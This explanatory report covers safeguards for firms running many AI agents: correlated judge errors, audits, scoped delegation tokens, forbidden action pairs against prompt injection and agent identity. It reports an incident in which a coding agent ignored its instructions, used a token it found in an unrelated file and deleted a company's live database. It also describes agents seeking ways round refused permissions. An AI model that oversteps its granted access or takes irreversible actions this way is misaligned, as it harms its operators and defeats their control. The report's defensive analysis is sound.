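Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause makes several agents or checks fail together. Extra votes can remove only the errors that agents don't share. Shared errors also make agreement much weaker evidence that an answer is right. A unanimous answer from the three agents is wrong about once in 6,900 times if they err independently, but once in 37 if half their errors are shared.

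The same problem arises when one check follows another. The classifier that approves actions in the 200-agent firm misses about 17% of serious errors, or 1.7 a day. Suppose a second model reads every action afterwards and also misses 17%. If the misses were independent, about 0.3 errors a day would escape both checks. If half of each model's misses had a shared cause, about 0.9 errors a day would escape both.

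### How alike models' errors are

Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. On the first, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the second, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did accurate models from different companies. Goel and colleagues also found that more accurate models agreed more, using 130 models and a measure that corrects for agreement by chance, so the trend isn't simply a result of better models agreeing on more right answers.

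Newer studies measure how strongly errors coincide and convert this into a number of independent votes. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ (0 for unrelated errors, 1 for identical ones), they are worth:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this to nine models from seven families, which decided whether one sentence follows from another. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), models chose the better of two responses. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check labels for online shops.

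| Judges | Average error correlation | Worth in independent votes |
|---|---|---|
| Ten judges from five small open models (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (same study) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Nine models (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 21 combinations (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |

In the voting example with half the errors shared, the correlation is 0.49, so that assumption is realistic for leading models. As the number of judges (n) grows, the effective number of independent judges (n_eff) approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. At Kohli's correlation, even a thousand judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent ones.

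GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 made the same error 7.7 times as often as chance would predict, although three different companies built them. Their majority was still right 93% of the time, compared with 60% for the ten small-model judges on the same examples. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim also caution that n_eff describes the amount of evidence and does not predict how accurate a vote will be. Adding small models to six leading ones doubled n_eff, from 1.9 to 3.8, but the larger panel was slightly less accurate than the three leading models alone.

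A panel may not beat its best member. Kohli's panel was 0.2 percentage points ahead of the best judge on one dataset and 6.5 and 2.5 points behind on two others. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions and the best single model on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but voting could not identify which one. The *SynthAVE* panel did beat all its members. Voting seems to help most when the members are about equally good and fail on different cases. A firm needs a set of cases with known answers to check whether its panel meets these conditions.

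Here too, unanimity was weaker evidence than it seems. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while judges who made errors independently would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. Some of the errors may be defensible, because answers were scored against the majority view of 100 people and many of the sentences were ambiguous.

Correlations between pairs don't determine how often a whole panel fails. Suppose three checkers each fail on half of all cases, and any two fail together on a quarter, as they would if independent. All three could still fail together on no cases, or on as many as a quarter. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) therefore counted joint failures directly. All 67 models got the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%) wrong, while a statistical model built from the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%.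 No vote could have answered those problems correctly, because a vote can only select an answer that some member gave.

Chen also asked 79 science questions in two forms. When the questions were multiple choice, at least one model chose the right answer to each. When the models had to write their own answers, there were ten questions that every model got wrong. A firm's work is mostly closer to writing answers than choosing them, so published multiple-choice results may make panels look safer than they would be in an office.

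Using models from different companies reduces shared errors only modestly. In *SynthAVE*, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, but Hossain, Yousefi and Lim found almost no difference between leading models from the same provider and from different ones. It is probably better to combine different kinds of check, such as comparing a payment made by a model with the bank statement, which doesn't depend on the model's training data.

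The vote need not be a simple majority either. Missing a serious error usually does more harm than a needless second look, so a firm might investigate whenever one of three judges objects, although this still won't catch an error that all three miss. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) studied 174,384 votes by 28 models on yes-or-no screening tasks. Setting the required number of votes according to how serious each kind of mistake was reduced losses by about 13% compared with a majority rule.

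### Voting on every step

Agents can also vote within a task, on each step before it takes effect. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues tried this on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). The player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, so an agent that errs on one move in 1,000 would make about 1,000 mistakes.

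Their system handles each move as a separate task:

1. It gives a fresh copy of the model the strategy, the position of the disks and the previous move, and asks for the next move and the resulting position.
2. It discards the response if it is too long or badly formatted.
3. It keeps asking until one answer is ahead of every other by k votes.
4. It makes that move and passes the new position to the next agent.

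Let p be the chance that a single response is right. In the worst case, all wrong responses agree with each other. The right answer then wins the vote with probability:

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

| Required lead (k) | Chance of a wrong move if p = 99.9% | Chance of solving the whole puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no vote) | 1 in 1,000 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | 99.9% |

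Each extra vote in the required lead makes a wrong move about 1,000 times rarer, so the lead needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps. With a lead of three, a task ten times as long would still succeed 99% of the time. The method becomes far more expensive if each agent handles many steps at once, because two long sequences rarely match exactly.

Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, and required a lead of three votes. The system completed every move without an error. Most moves needed only three valid responses, so voting roughly tripled the cost of a single pass. One move took 18 rounds, which suggests that errors were not spread evenly over the steps. The error rate was around 0.1% for short responses but rose to about 10% for those longer than about 700 tokens. Discarding suspect responses reduced the number of moves that began with two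 wrong votes.

The puzzle suits the method unusually well. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the agents had only to carry it out. Each position fits in a few lines and contains everything an agent needs, and each move has one right answer, so the software can count votes by comparing text. Because the right moves were known, they could also measure p in advance and choose k accordingly. (A short conventional program solves the puzzle too, as they acknowledge. Their aim was to test error correction.)

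Open-ended work lacks most of these features. Two good replies to a customer will differ in wording, so vote-counting software would need another model to decide whether they amount to the same answer. Nobody supplies the steps in advance, and if the plan is wrong, agents that follow it perfectly will complete the wrong task. Voting also makes errors more likely on any step where the model usually makes the same mistake. If the model gives one particular wrong answer 60% of the time and the right answer otherwise, the right answer wins only 23% of votes when a lead of three is required, and 8% when a lead of six is required.

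Such steps are common outside puzzles. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates. Each model's repeated answers to a question varied at random around a typical answer, and averaging removes that variation. But the typical answers were also off, and different models tended to err in the same direction on the same questions, with a correlation of about 0.65. Asking the same model again or asking another model does not correct this shared error. For the 200-agent firm, step-level voting would suit reading an account number from an invoice much better than deciding how to settle a dispute with a supplier.

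### Auditing a random sample

A firm that cannot have experts check everything can have them check a random sample. If the 200-agent firm audits 5% of its 10,000 daily actions, it makes 500 checks, a little over one reviewer's work at a minute each. Each of the ten serious errors has a 5% chance of being in the sample. The chance that the sample contains at least one is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

This assumes that reviewers recognise every error they see. If they caught 76%, as people did with the best prompts in the approval experiment, the chance of finding at least one error in a day would be 32%. If they caught 13.6%, as the professional testers did, it would be under 7%. The approval classifier also leaves fewer errors to find, 1.7 a day instead of ten, so even reviewers who recognised every error they saw would find at least one on only about 8% of days.

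A random audit is a poor way to catch individual errors. If the agents make ten serious errors a day, it would find one every two days on average. It is much better at measuring the error rate. In 20 days the firm would make 10,000 checks and expect to find ten errors. If it found ten, it could conclude with 95% confidence that its agents make between about five and 18 serious errors a day. Because the sample is random, the estimate includes kinds of error that nobody thought to test for, provided the reviewers recognise them.

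The precision of the estimate depends mainly on the number of checks and hardly at all on the share of actions checked. With 2,000 agents and the same error rate, 500 checks a day would measure that rate equally well but would cover only 0.5% of the actions and leave ten times as many errors in place.

The firm can find more errors by sampling risky actions more heavily, if those actions have a higher error rate than the rest. Suppose it classes 1,000 of the daily actions, such as payments to new accounts, as high-risk and uses 400 of its 500 checks on them. It then checks 40% of the high-risk actions and about 1.1% of the others.

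| Serious errors in the high-risk group | Chance of finding at least one, uniform audit | Chance of finding at least one, weighted audit |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 40% | 97% |
| 1 of 10 (classification no better than chance) | 40% | 46% |
| 0 of 10 | 40% | 11% |

Weighting helps a lot if the classification is any good and does little harm if it is worthless. It does more harm when errors are concentrated where the firm expects none, so some checks have to stay in the low-risk group. To estimate the total number of errors from a weighted sample, the firm counts each error it finds as one divided by its chance of selection. An error in the high-risk group counts as 2.5, and one in the low-risk group as 90. A single error found in the low-risk group can therefore change the estimate drastically, so the firm would need several weeks of results before relying on it. The weights should also reflect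 the size of the possible loss.

Shared faults, which are damaging to voting, are comparatively easy for an audit to detect. If a model update causes each of the 200 agents to make one additional serious error a day, a 5% audit is almost certain to include at least one on the first day. The firm can then search the day's records for the same mistake. A fault confined to one agent can go undetected for much longer. If it causes one serious error a day, the audit will take 20 days on average to find it. If each error sends $50,000 to the wrong account, the firm will have misdirected $1 million by then.

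## Limiting the authority that agents receive and pass on

An audit may take weeks to find a faulty agent, but an agent can do lasting damage in seconds. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent took about nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental businesses. Jer Crane, the company's founder, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

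The agent, Cursor running the model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes. It encountered a credential that did not match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, or unit of storage. This required an API token, which a program presents to an online service in place of a password, and the agent found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave full access to the company's account at Railway, its hosting provider. The deleted volume held the live database, and the backups seemed to have been deleted too.

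The next morning, people arrived to collect cars that the rental businesses had no record of. PocketOS had to fall back on a three-month-old copy. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Railway later restored the data, within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane.

The agent's standing instructions prohibited destructive commands that the user had not requested. Crane concluded that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing". Muruaga (2026) makes the same argument about agents in general in *Bounded Agents*. A check that runs outside the model, on the only route to the database, still applies when the model ignores an instruction to ask before deleting.

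Crane also wrote that Railway offered no way to restrict a token. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway employee Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. The narrower tokens he lists for a company's own use restrict where the holder can act, for example to one project or environment, but PocketOS needed a restriction on what the holder could do there. A token for the production environment would apparently still have allowed the deletion.

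### Limits on a single agent

Security engineers call the missing principle least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. Several other limits might have helped PocketOS.

| Limit | Likely effect in the PocketOS case |
|---|---|
| Token that can only change domains | Railway refuses the deletion |
| Token that expires after an hour | The token no longer works when the agent finds it |
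| Sandbox without access to unrelated files | The agent never finds the token |
| Limit of one deletion a day | None, because one deletion was enough |
| 48-hour delay before deletion | The agent's request succeeds, but PocketOS can cancel it |
| Revoking the token once someone notices | Too late |

The sandbox matters because the agent was already restricted when the trouble began. Its own credential did not work, so it looked for another. Narrower permissions lead to more refused requests, and some agents will look for a way around them. An agent's real authority therefore includes every credential it can reach, whether or not anyone meant it to have them.

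Making actions reversible limits the damage without requiring anyone to predict the mistake. Railway's website already held deleted volumes for 48 hours, but deletions through its API took effect at once. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), a notice from the following week, extends the delay to the API. An undo period only helps if someone notices the error before it ends. PocketOS noticed immediately, but in the 200-agent firm, where the audit takes about 20 days to find a fault in one agent, a 48-hour delay would nearly always run out first. The firm would need a faster check on delayed actions, such as matching each payment against its purchase order before the bank sends it.

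Spending limits reduce the cost of errors that nobody notices. In the earlier example, an agent that sent $50,000 a day to the wrong account misdirected $1 million before the audit found the error. If the firm had limited each agent to $5,000 a day in payments to new accounts, the same fault would have cost at most $100,000. However, 200 agents with that limit could pay out $1 million in a day if a shared fault affected all of them, so the firm also needs a limit on their combined payments.

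Shared limits are harder to enforce than individual ones. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) describe an agent that is allowed to buy one item and delegates to two purchasing agents, each allowed to buy one. Both obey their limits, but together they buy two. To prevent this, the system has to check the remaining allowance and reserve part of it in one indivisible step, before either purchase.

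Retries can also make an agent exceed a limit. If a purchase times out, the order may have gone through anyway. Ordinary software repeats the request with the same identifier so the seller can recognise the duplicate. An agent may instead split the order or switch to another supplier, so the identifiers no longer match.

Revoking an agent's authority affects only what has not yet happened. As Zhou and Zhang explain, it can stop an agent from reading more files, but it doesn't cancel a request that another service has already accepted, and nothing can recall information that someone has already received. If a payment may or may not have gone through, the system should keep counting it against the spending limit until the bank confirms the outcome.

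Software can revoke authority faster than a person could. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) gives each agent a trust score t between 0 and 1. The score rises to t + 0.01(1 − t) after a normal result and falls to 0.7t after an anomaly, such as a refused request. An agent that starts at 0.8 drops to 0.56, then 0.39, then 0.27 after three anomalies in a row. It loses permission to change anything after the second anomaly and goes into a sandbox after the third.

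The rule deliberately makes an agent's score recover slowly after an anomaly. In their sample policy for a bank, an agent needs a score of 0.8 to send money. One anomaly therefore suspends the agent's payments until it has had 79 normal results, or about a day and a half of consequential actions for an agent in the 200-agent firm. A mistaken refusal has the same effect as a justified one, so the firm would have to consider its false-block rate when setting the penalties.

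### Passing authority down a chain

When an orchestrator hands work to another agent, that agent needs some authority of its own. If the orchestrator shared its password, the second agent could do everything the orchestrator can. Attenuation is the rule that authority may shrink as it passes from one agent to the next but never grow.

In *AIP*, Prakash (2026) presents a protocol that enforces this rule with digital signatures. Only the holder of a private key can make such a signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. In his example, a person asks an orchestrator to research climate policy, and the orchestrator delegates the search to a specialist agent. Each party adds a signed block to a single token that travels with the work.

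| Signed by | Tools allowed | Spending ceiling | Other contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's system | Search and email | $5.00 | Expires in 30 minutes; allows at most three delegations |
| The orchestrator | Search | $1.00 | The specialist's name and the purpose of the task |
| The specialist, when finished | | | A fingerprint of the result and the cost, $0.03 |

The specialist sends the token to the search service along with its query. Before it answers, the service performs these steps:

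1. It looks up the public key of the person's system.
2. It checks the signature on every block.
3. It checks that the token has not expired and that the chain is not too long.
4. It checks that every block allows the search tool.

If the specialist presented the same token to an email service, the service would refuse. The first block allows email but the second does not, and a request has to satisfy both. The specialist cannot restore the permission by adding another block, because later blocks can only add restrictions.

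The search service has no record of what the specialist has spent elsewhere, so a token with a $1 ceiling could pay for a $1 purchase at each of five services. Prakash leaves running totals to the software that operates the agents. The last block is only the specialist's own account of its work, unless the orchestrator or an outside party checks the result and signs as well.

Muruaga expresses attenuation mathematically. An agent's scope S consists of the resources it may use (R), the types of action it may take (A), the classes of data it may handle (D) and the combinations of actions it must not perform (X). An agent that receives work gets the overlap between the delegating agent's scope and the scope of its own role:

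S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The symbol ∩ keeps what both scopes contain, and ∪ keeps what either contains. Suppose an orchestrator that can read and pay, using invoices and supplier records, delegates to an agent whose role is to read and email, using invoices and contracts. The second agent can then only read invoices. Any combination prohibited in either scope remains prohibited after delegation.

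An attacker who takes over an agent further down the chain can therefore never reach more than one who takes over an agent higher up. Muruaga proves this on the condition that each agent also inherits a record of how much of the shared budget the agents above it have used. But the proof also holds if authority stays the same at every hop. An orchestrator that passes on all its authority still obeys the rule, and the chain is then no safer than if its agents shared a password. Someone still has to decide how much to reduce each agent's authority.

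A token can also omit restrictions that the policy contains. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system records this correctly but then issues a token that permits sending mail without these limits. The mail service verifies the token and delivers the summary to Bob. Every component has worked as designed, so testing them separately would not reveal the fault. The firm has to compare everything the token allows with what the user approved.

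### OAuth, macaroons and Biscuit

Prakash builds on Biscuit, one of several existing token formats. The most common alternative is OAuth, the standard that lets a person give an app limited access to an account without sharing a password. An authorization server issues OAuth tokens. In token exchange, an agent sends its token to the server and receives a different one for the next hop.

A macaroon is a token that its holder can narrow without contacting anyone. The service that issues it starts with a secret key k and calculates a signature with a keyed hash, a function H that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Each new restriction produces a new signature from the previous one:

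s₀ = H(k, token name)

sᵢ = H(sᵢ₋₁, restriction i)

An agent that holds s₁ can add "read only", calculate s₂ and hand over s₂ alone. The next agent cannot recover s₁ from s₂, so it cannot remove the restriction. The service holds k, so it can check the whole chain by recalculating it. But anyone who can check a macaroon this way can also create one, which may be acceptable within one company but is dangerous between companies.

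Biscuit still lets a holder narrow a token offline, but it uses public-key signatures instead of a shared secret, so a service can check a token without being able to forge it. Its small logic language for restrictions can combine conditions on tools, time and money.

| | OAuth token exchange | Macaroon | Biscuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can narrow a token | The authorization server | Any holder, offline | Any holder, offline |
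| Main strength | Mature and widely supported | Small and simple | Safe for outsiders to check |
| Main drawback for agents | Each hop requires a server | Whoever checks a token can forge one | No built-in way to establish who an agent is |

Prakash writes that OAuth token exchange produces a new token with no record of the original chain of delegation, but Muruaga points out that the token format has nested fields for listing each party that acted. A firm that fills in those fields can reconstruct who delegated to whom, but the list does not narrow anyone's authority.

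Tokens are small and quick to check. In Prakash's tests, each delegation added 340 to 380 bytes, and verifying a chain of five took less than a millisecond. In ten runs where an orchestrator and a specialist both called the model Gemini 2.5 Flash, the token work averaged 2.35 milliseconds out of 2.75 seconds, or less than 0.1%. At that rate, the 200-agent firm would need about 24 seconds of computing a day for 10,000 actions. Fetching a key from a distant server would add to this.

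The protocol also rejected all 600 attacks that Prakash tried, but these were six attacks of his own design, each repeated 100 times. The result shows only that the software enforces its rules against those six attacks.

### Permissions that are harmful together

An agent may have good reason to read confidential files and to send email. With both permissions, it can email a confidential file to a stranger, and a system that checks each action separately will approve both steps. An attacker can use prompt injection to make the agent do this. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, because a program uses its valid authority on behalf of someone who has none.

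Better models reduce the danger but have not removed it. Muruaga cites a test by the security company Gray Swan in which 13 leading models faced 272,000 prompt injection attempts. Every model was vulnerable to some of them, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%.

His own remedy is to keep a history of each session and a list of forbidden pairs of actions. If the list contains "read confidential data" and "send outside the company", an agent that has done one can no longer do the other. An attacker might get around this by copying the data into a harmless-looking document and sending it to a colleague, so the system also has rules for longer sequences, such as read, then write, then send internally.

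Muruaga proves that the listed pairs of actions are enough to prevent every forbidden outcome if each outcome requires both actions in at least one listed pair. Whichever action comes second, the system refuses it because the first is already in the history. The list must stay fixed during the session. The system must also check actions one at a time, since two agents acting at the same moment could otherwise both pass before either action entered the history.

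To test this, Muruaga assumed that the attack on the model had already succeeded. He inserted the attacker's action directly into the agent's run after its first legitimate step. The tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks.

| Type of attack | Success without the system | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data or money out | 75% to 100%, depending on the domain | 0% |
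| Deleting or destroying | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Tampering, such as false calendar entries | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The system also stopped all 544 data-stealing attacks in another benchmark, InjecAgent. When Muruaga removed a single pair from the list, 39.9% of the attacks succeeded, so the protection depends heavily on whoever writes the list. Muruaga starts from the outcomes to prevent, and needed only three to nine pairs in each domain, without having to consider every possible pair (1,225 for 50 types of action).

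The protection reduces the number of tasks completed. The figures below are for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on tasks that included an attempted injection. In the strict setting, the system refused every high-impact action. In the other setting, a simulated person approved high-impact actions that broke no other rule.

| Domain | Tasks completed without the system | Strict setting | With simulated approval |
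|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 96.2% | 81.5% | 86.7% |
| Banking | 68.8% | 50.0% | 58.8% |
| Travel | 59.8% | 55.7% | 60.0% |
| Messaging | 73.0% | 56.5% | 60.0% |

Completion, weighted by the number of cases, fell by 13.9 percentage points in the strict setting and 8.6 with approval. The second figure may be optimistic because it assumes a person is always available. All the benchmarks are synthetic, and Muruaga designed the more adaptive attacks himself.

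The history also covers only one session. One agent in the 200-agent firm could save a confidential summary in a shared folder on Monday, and another could email it on Tuesday without breaking any rule.

More fundamentally, some tasks require both actions in a forbidden pair. An agent that emails an auditor the totals from confidential invoices, for example, has to read the invoices and send an email. Muruaga lets the user authorise such a pair before the session starts, but the ban then offers no protection in exactly the sessions where a leak is possible.

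Tracking where data came from can distinguish the totals from the full invoices. CaMeL, a 2025 system that Zhou and Zhang describe, separates the part that plans from the part that processes data. For the auditor's request, the planning part would set out the steps of reading the invoices, adding up the totals and sending the sum, while the other part would read the invoices. A program called an interpreter carries out the plan and records which values each new value depends on. Before the email is sent, the interpreter checks whether the rules let the sum go to this recipient. An instruction hidden in an invoice might distort a total, but it could not add a step to the plan. Because the totals depend on the confidential invoices, someone must write a rule that permits the totals to be released.

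This separation suits tasks whose steps are clear from the start, but Zhou and Zhang note that an agent often discovers what it needs only after seeing some results. For work split among several agents, a later system, multi-CaMeL, passes trusted instructions and outside data through separate channels. Another, GAAP, keeps a history of disclosures across tasks, which addresses the problem of the shared folder.

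AgentCap, a system by Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, tracks origins more selectively, checking only the details an attacker would most want to change, such as the recipient of a payment. It accepts a recipient who appears in the user's request or another trusted source and rejects one who appears only in untrusted text. It also issues a separate token for each action. In the bank policy, each token lasts 30 seconds and allows a single payment.

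They tested it on 949 AgentDojo cases with injected instructions and two older OpenAI models:

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded without AgentCap | 45.6% | 33.2% |
| Attacks that succeeded with AgentCap | 5.1% | 0% |
| Change in tasks completed under attack | +1.3 points | −0.6 points |
| Change in tasks completed with no attack | −3.1 points | −7.2 points |

With GPT-4o, the agent completed slightly more of its tasks under attack, possibly because fewer injections diverted it. The drawbacks appeared mostly when there was no attack, as is the case for most firms nearly all the time.

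By the 3/n rule, no successes in 949 attempts would be consistent with a true success rate of up to 0.3%. A real attacker's chances could be higher, because the test used a fixed set of attacks, while a real attacker could look for gaps in the policy. Some attacks that succeeded with GPT-4o used details the policy didn't protect, or fields nobody had marked as untrusted.

Choosing which sources to trust is also difficult in ordinary work. The account number on an invoice comes from outside the firm, so a careful policy would treat it as untrusted and accept only accounts in the supplier records. That would block payment of a forged invoice, but also the first payment to every new supplier until someone had added the account. If an agent can edit the supplier records, an attacker can target the records instead.

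Rules can also conflict. AgentCap includes a program that checks a policy before use. In a sample policy for customer service, it found that no agent could ever delete a customer, because one rule required the agent to hold another permission first and a second rule forbade holding both at once. Such a mistake is safe but frustrating, and a firm might respond by loosening the rules too far.

### Matching authority to the task

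A firm that restricted every task as tightly as a large payment would lose much of the benefit of using agents. Tomašev and colleagues propose that authority should depend on features of the task such as reversibility, verifiability and criticality (how important the task is and how severe the consequences of failure would be).

For routine tasks that are low-stakes and easy to reverse, they would give agents standing permissions. For critical tasks, an agent would receive permission only when needed and only for the duration of the task, with a person's approval if necessary. If the result of a task is too hard to verify, they recommend dividing the task into smaller parts until the result of each part can be checked. The whole procedure can be skipped for very simple tasks, since the overhead might outweigh the task's value.

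Applied to the 200-agent firm, the proposal might look like this:

| Task | Criticality | Reversibility | Verifiability | Suitable authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting a report | Low | High | High | Standing permission |
| Paying a known supplier $200 | Low | Medium | High, from the order and receipt | Standing permission with a daily limit |
| Changing a supplier's bank details | High | High until the next payment | High, by calling the supplier | Permission for one change, after approval |
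| Settling a customer dispute | Medium | Low | Low | Permission to draft a reply, which a person sends |

They also separate the authority to do something from the authority to pass it on. An agent might be able to use a payment system but unable to judge whether another agent is fit to use it. It would then have permission to pay but would need an outside check before delegating that permission. If monitoring software detects suspicious behaviour, an automatic circuit breaker would cancel the tokens along the whole chain, including those the suspect agent had given to others.

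Tomašev and colleagues proposed the framework but did not test it. They also did not settle how to weigh the three features when they conflict. For example, a reversible action that is hard to verify may be more dangerous than it looks, because the time for undoing it can pass before anyone knows it was wrong.

It also matters who rates the criticality of a task. By its own later account, the PocketOS agent had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment, so it would presumably have rated the action low if asked. A firm can avoid depending on the agent's rating by rating operations in advance, so that deleting a volume counts as critical whatever the reason for it.

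### What limits on authority cannot decide

An agent can make a bad choice among the actions it is permitted to take. It can pay the right supplier, within its limit, for goods that never arrived, or give a large refund to a customer who did not ask for one. Muruaga states that his system does not try to prevent such choices. In the InjecAgent tests, attacks that needed only one permitted action still succeeded in 60.4% of cases. Of the 18 attacks that got through on AgentDojo, 12 created a calendar event, the same type of action as the legitimate task.

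Rules can narrow this gap by checking the details of an action, as AgentCap does with recipients, but those details do not show whether the action is a good idea. AgentCap also requires the model to declare a purpose for each request, chosen from an approved list. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao use this declaration to restrict what a token can be used for. They do not treat it as evidence of what the agent is doing, because the model chooses the purpose itself and "pay a bill" covers paying the wrong bill as well as the right one.

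Limits are also hard to set when a request is vague, because someone has to choose them before anyone knows exactly what the task involves. An employee who asks an agent to sort out the overdue invoices may mean paying them, disputing them or finding out why they are late. Permissions broad enough for all three allow a lot of harm, but permissions for only one may block what the employee wanted.

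Even a clear request can require very different permissions, depending on how the agent carries it out. Zhou and Zhang compare two ways to prepare a report. One processes a few approved records on the firm's own computers, while the other collects a larger set and sends it to an outside service for analysis. A system that grants only the permissions the second plan requires follows least privilege for that plan, but still grants much more than the task needs.

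They therefore recommend choosing among plans by the authority each requires. An agent with authority G should look for an adequate plan π whose required authority, A(π), is within G (A(π) ⊆ G). If it finds none, it can ask for a specific extension of G. This suggests giving an agent permission only to look around at first, and granting more once it has a plan that a person can read. The employee with the overdue invoices could then see that the agent intended to pay all of them, and object.

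### The state of the standards

Most agreed standards concern the connection between an agent and a service. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which many agents use to connect to tools, has an OAuth-based authorization specification that covers access to a server, including checks that a token was meant for that server. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao note that it does not standardise limits on individual actions, where the details of an action come from, or which combinations of actions are forbidden. The Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A), which agents use to hand each other tasks, similarly covers authentication and broad permissions.

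Having a standard doesn't mean that people use it. Prakash cites a 2025 scan in which the security company Knostic found that none of about 2,000 MCP servers required authentication.

Longer chains of delegation have no settled standard. When Prakash reviewed the field in March 2026, the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, was discussing several drafts. One bound an agent's identity to its owner's but did not cover chains of several agents. Another passed the original principal's identity from service to service but gave each service the same authority as the one before. A third set out an overall model, but its authorization section still read "TODO Security". Prakash's protocol, Muruaga's system and AgentCap each provide part of what is missing, but each comes from only one or two researchers, and a firm that adopts one cannot assume that its suppliers will recognise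 the tokens.

Railway now offers an MCP connection that uses short-lived tokens and lets users choose which projects an agent can reach. This would make another incident like the one at PocketOS less likely, if agents use the new connection. The PocketOS agent sent its request straight to the older API, using a token from a file on the user's computer. A company that adopts a safer connection also has to find and cancel the old tokens, or its agents can still use them.

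## Establishing which agent acted and what software it ran

A valid token shows what its holder is allowed to do, but the holder might not be the agent the token was meant for. An agent deleted the PocketOS database with a token it had found in an unrelated file, and nothing in the token showed where the agent had got it. The problem is harder when agents belong to different companies, because neither company can inspect the other's systems.

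Suppose the 200-agent firm needs 500 pumps, and its purchasing agent receives a quote that appears to come from a supplier's agent. Before relying on the quote, the firm may want evidence for four separate claims.

| Claim | Evidence | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier is responsible for the agent | Certificate signed by the supplier | The supplier may be dishonest or insolvent |
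| This agent sent the message | Signature made with the agent's private key | Someone may have stolen the key |
| The agent ran the approved model, instructions and tools | Attestation, recomputation, proof or statistical test | The approved setup may be unsuitable |
| The agent took these actions | Signed, tamper-evident log | Some actions may have bypassed the log |

Many firms lack even the first two kinds of evidence. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey in which only 21.9% of organisations gave agents their own identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared API keys. If ten agents share a key, a request made with it could have come from any of them. Agents also often act through a user's own account, so a service can't distinguish the agent from the person. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, recommends authenticating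 the two separately so that a record can identify both.

### Issuing, presenting and revoking a credential

Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, present a complete design for agents from different organisations. Each organisation runs a certificate authority, which is software that signs certificates for its own agents. For the pump quotation, the process would work like this:

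1. The supplier's agent receives a private key and a matching public key. Its identifier is a hash (a short fingerprint) of the public key.
2. The supplier's authority signs a certificate that links this identifier to the supplier, a role and an expiry date.
3. The supplier and the firm exchange their authorities' public keys.
4. The agent signs each message with its private key and attaches the certificate.
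5. The firm checks both signatures and the expiry date. It also checks that the authority vouches only for its own organisation and that nobody has revoked the certificate.

No authority stands above the two companies. An attacker who takes over the supplier's authority can create false agents for the supplier but not for anyone else.

Revoking a credential only works if recipients find out. *Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) describes a commercial system in which every credential has an expiry date and an address where recipients can check whether it is still valid. If the address doesn't respond, the system treats the check as failed. The sample credential lasts three months. If a credential instead lasted an hour, its owner could cancel it by not renewing it. For an agent that takes 50 consequential actions a day, a stolen credential would cover about 4,600 actions over three months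 but only about two in an hour, although a thief could act much faster than the agent.

If an agent's identifier depends on its key, replacing a stolen key also makes the agent look like a different agent. *NostrAgent* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) solves this by having the owner publish a hash of the agent's next key in advance. After a theft, the owner switches to the next key, and anyone can confirm that it matches the published hash. The agent keeps its name, delegated permissions and reputation. The system distributes these announcements through servers that do not synchronise, so a recipient that reads an outdated server may still accept the old key.

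### When an agent changes

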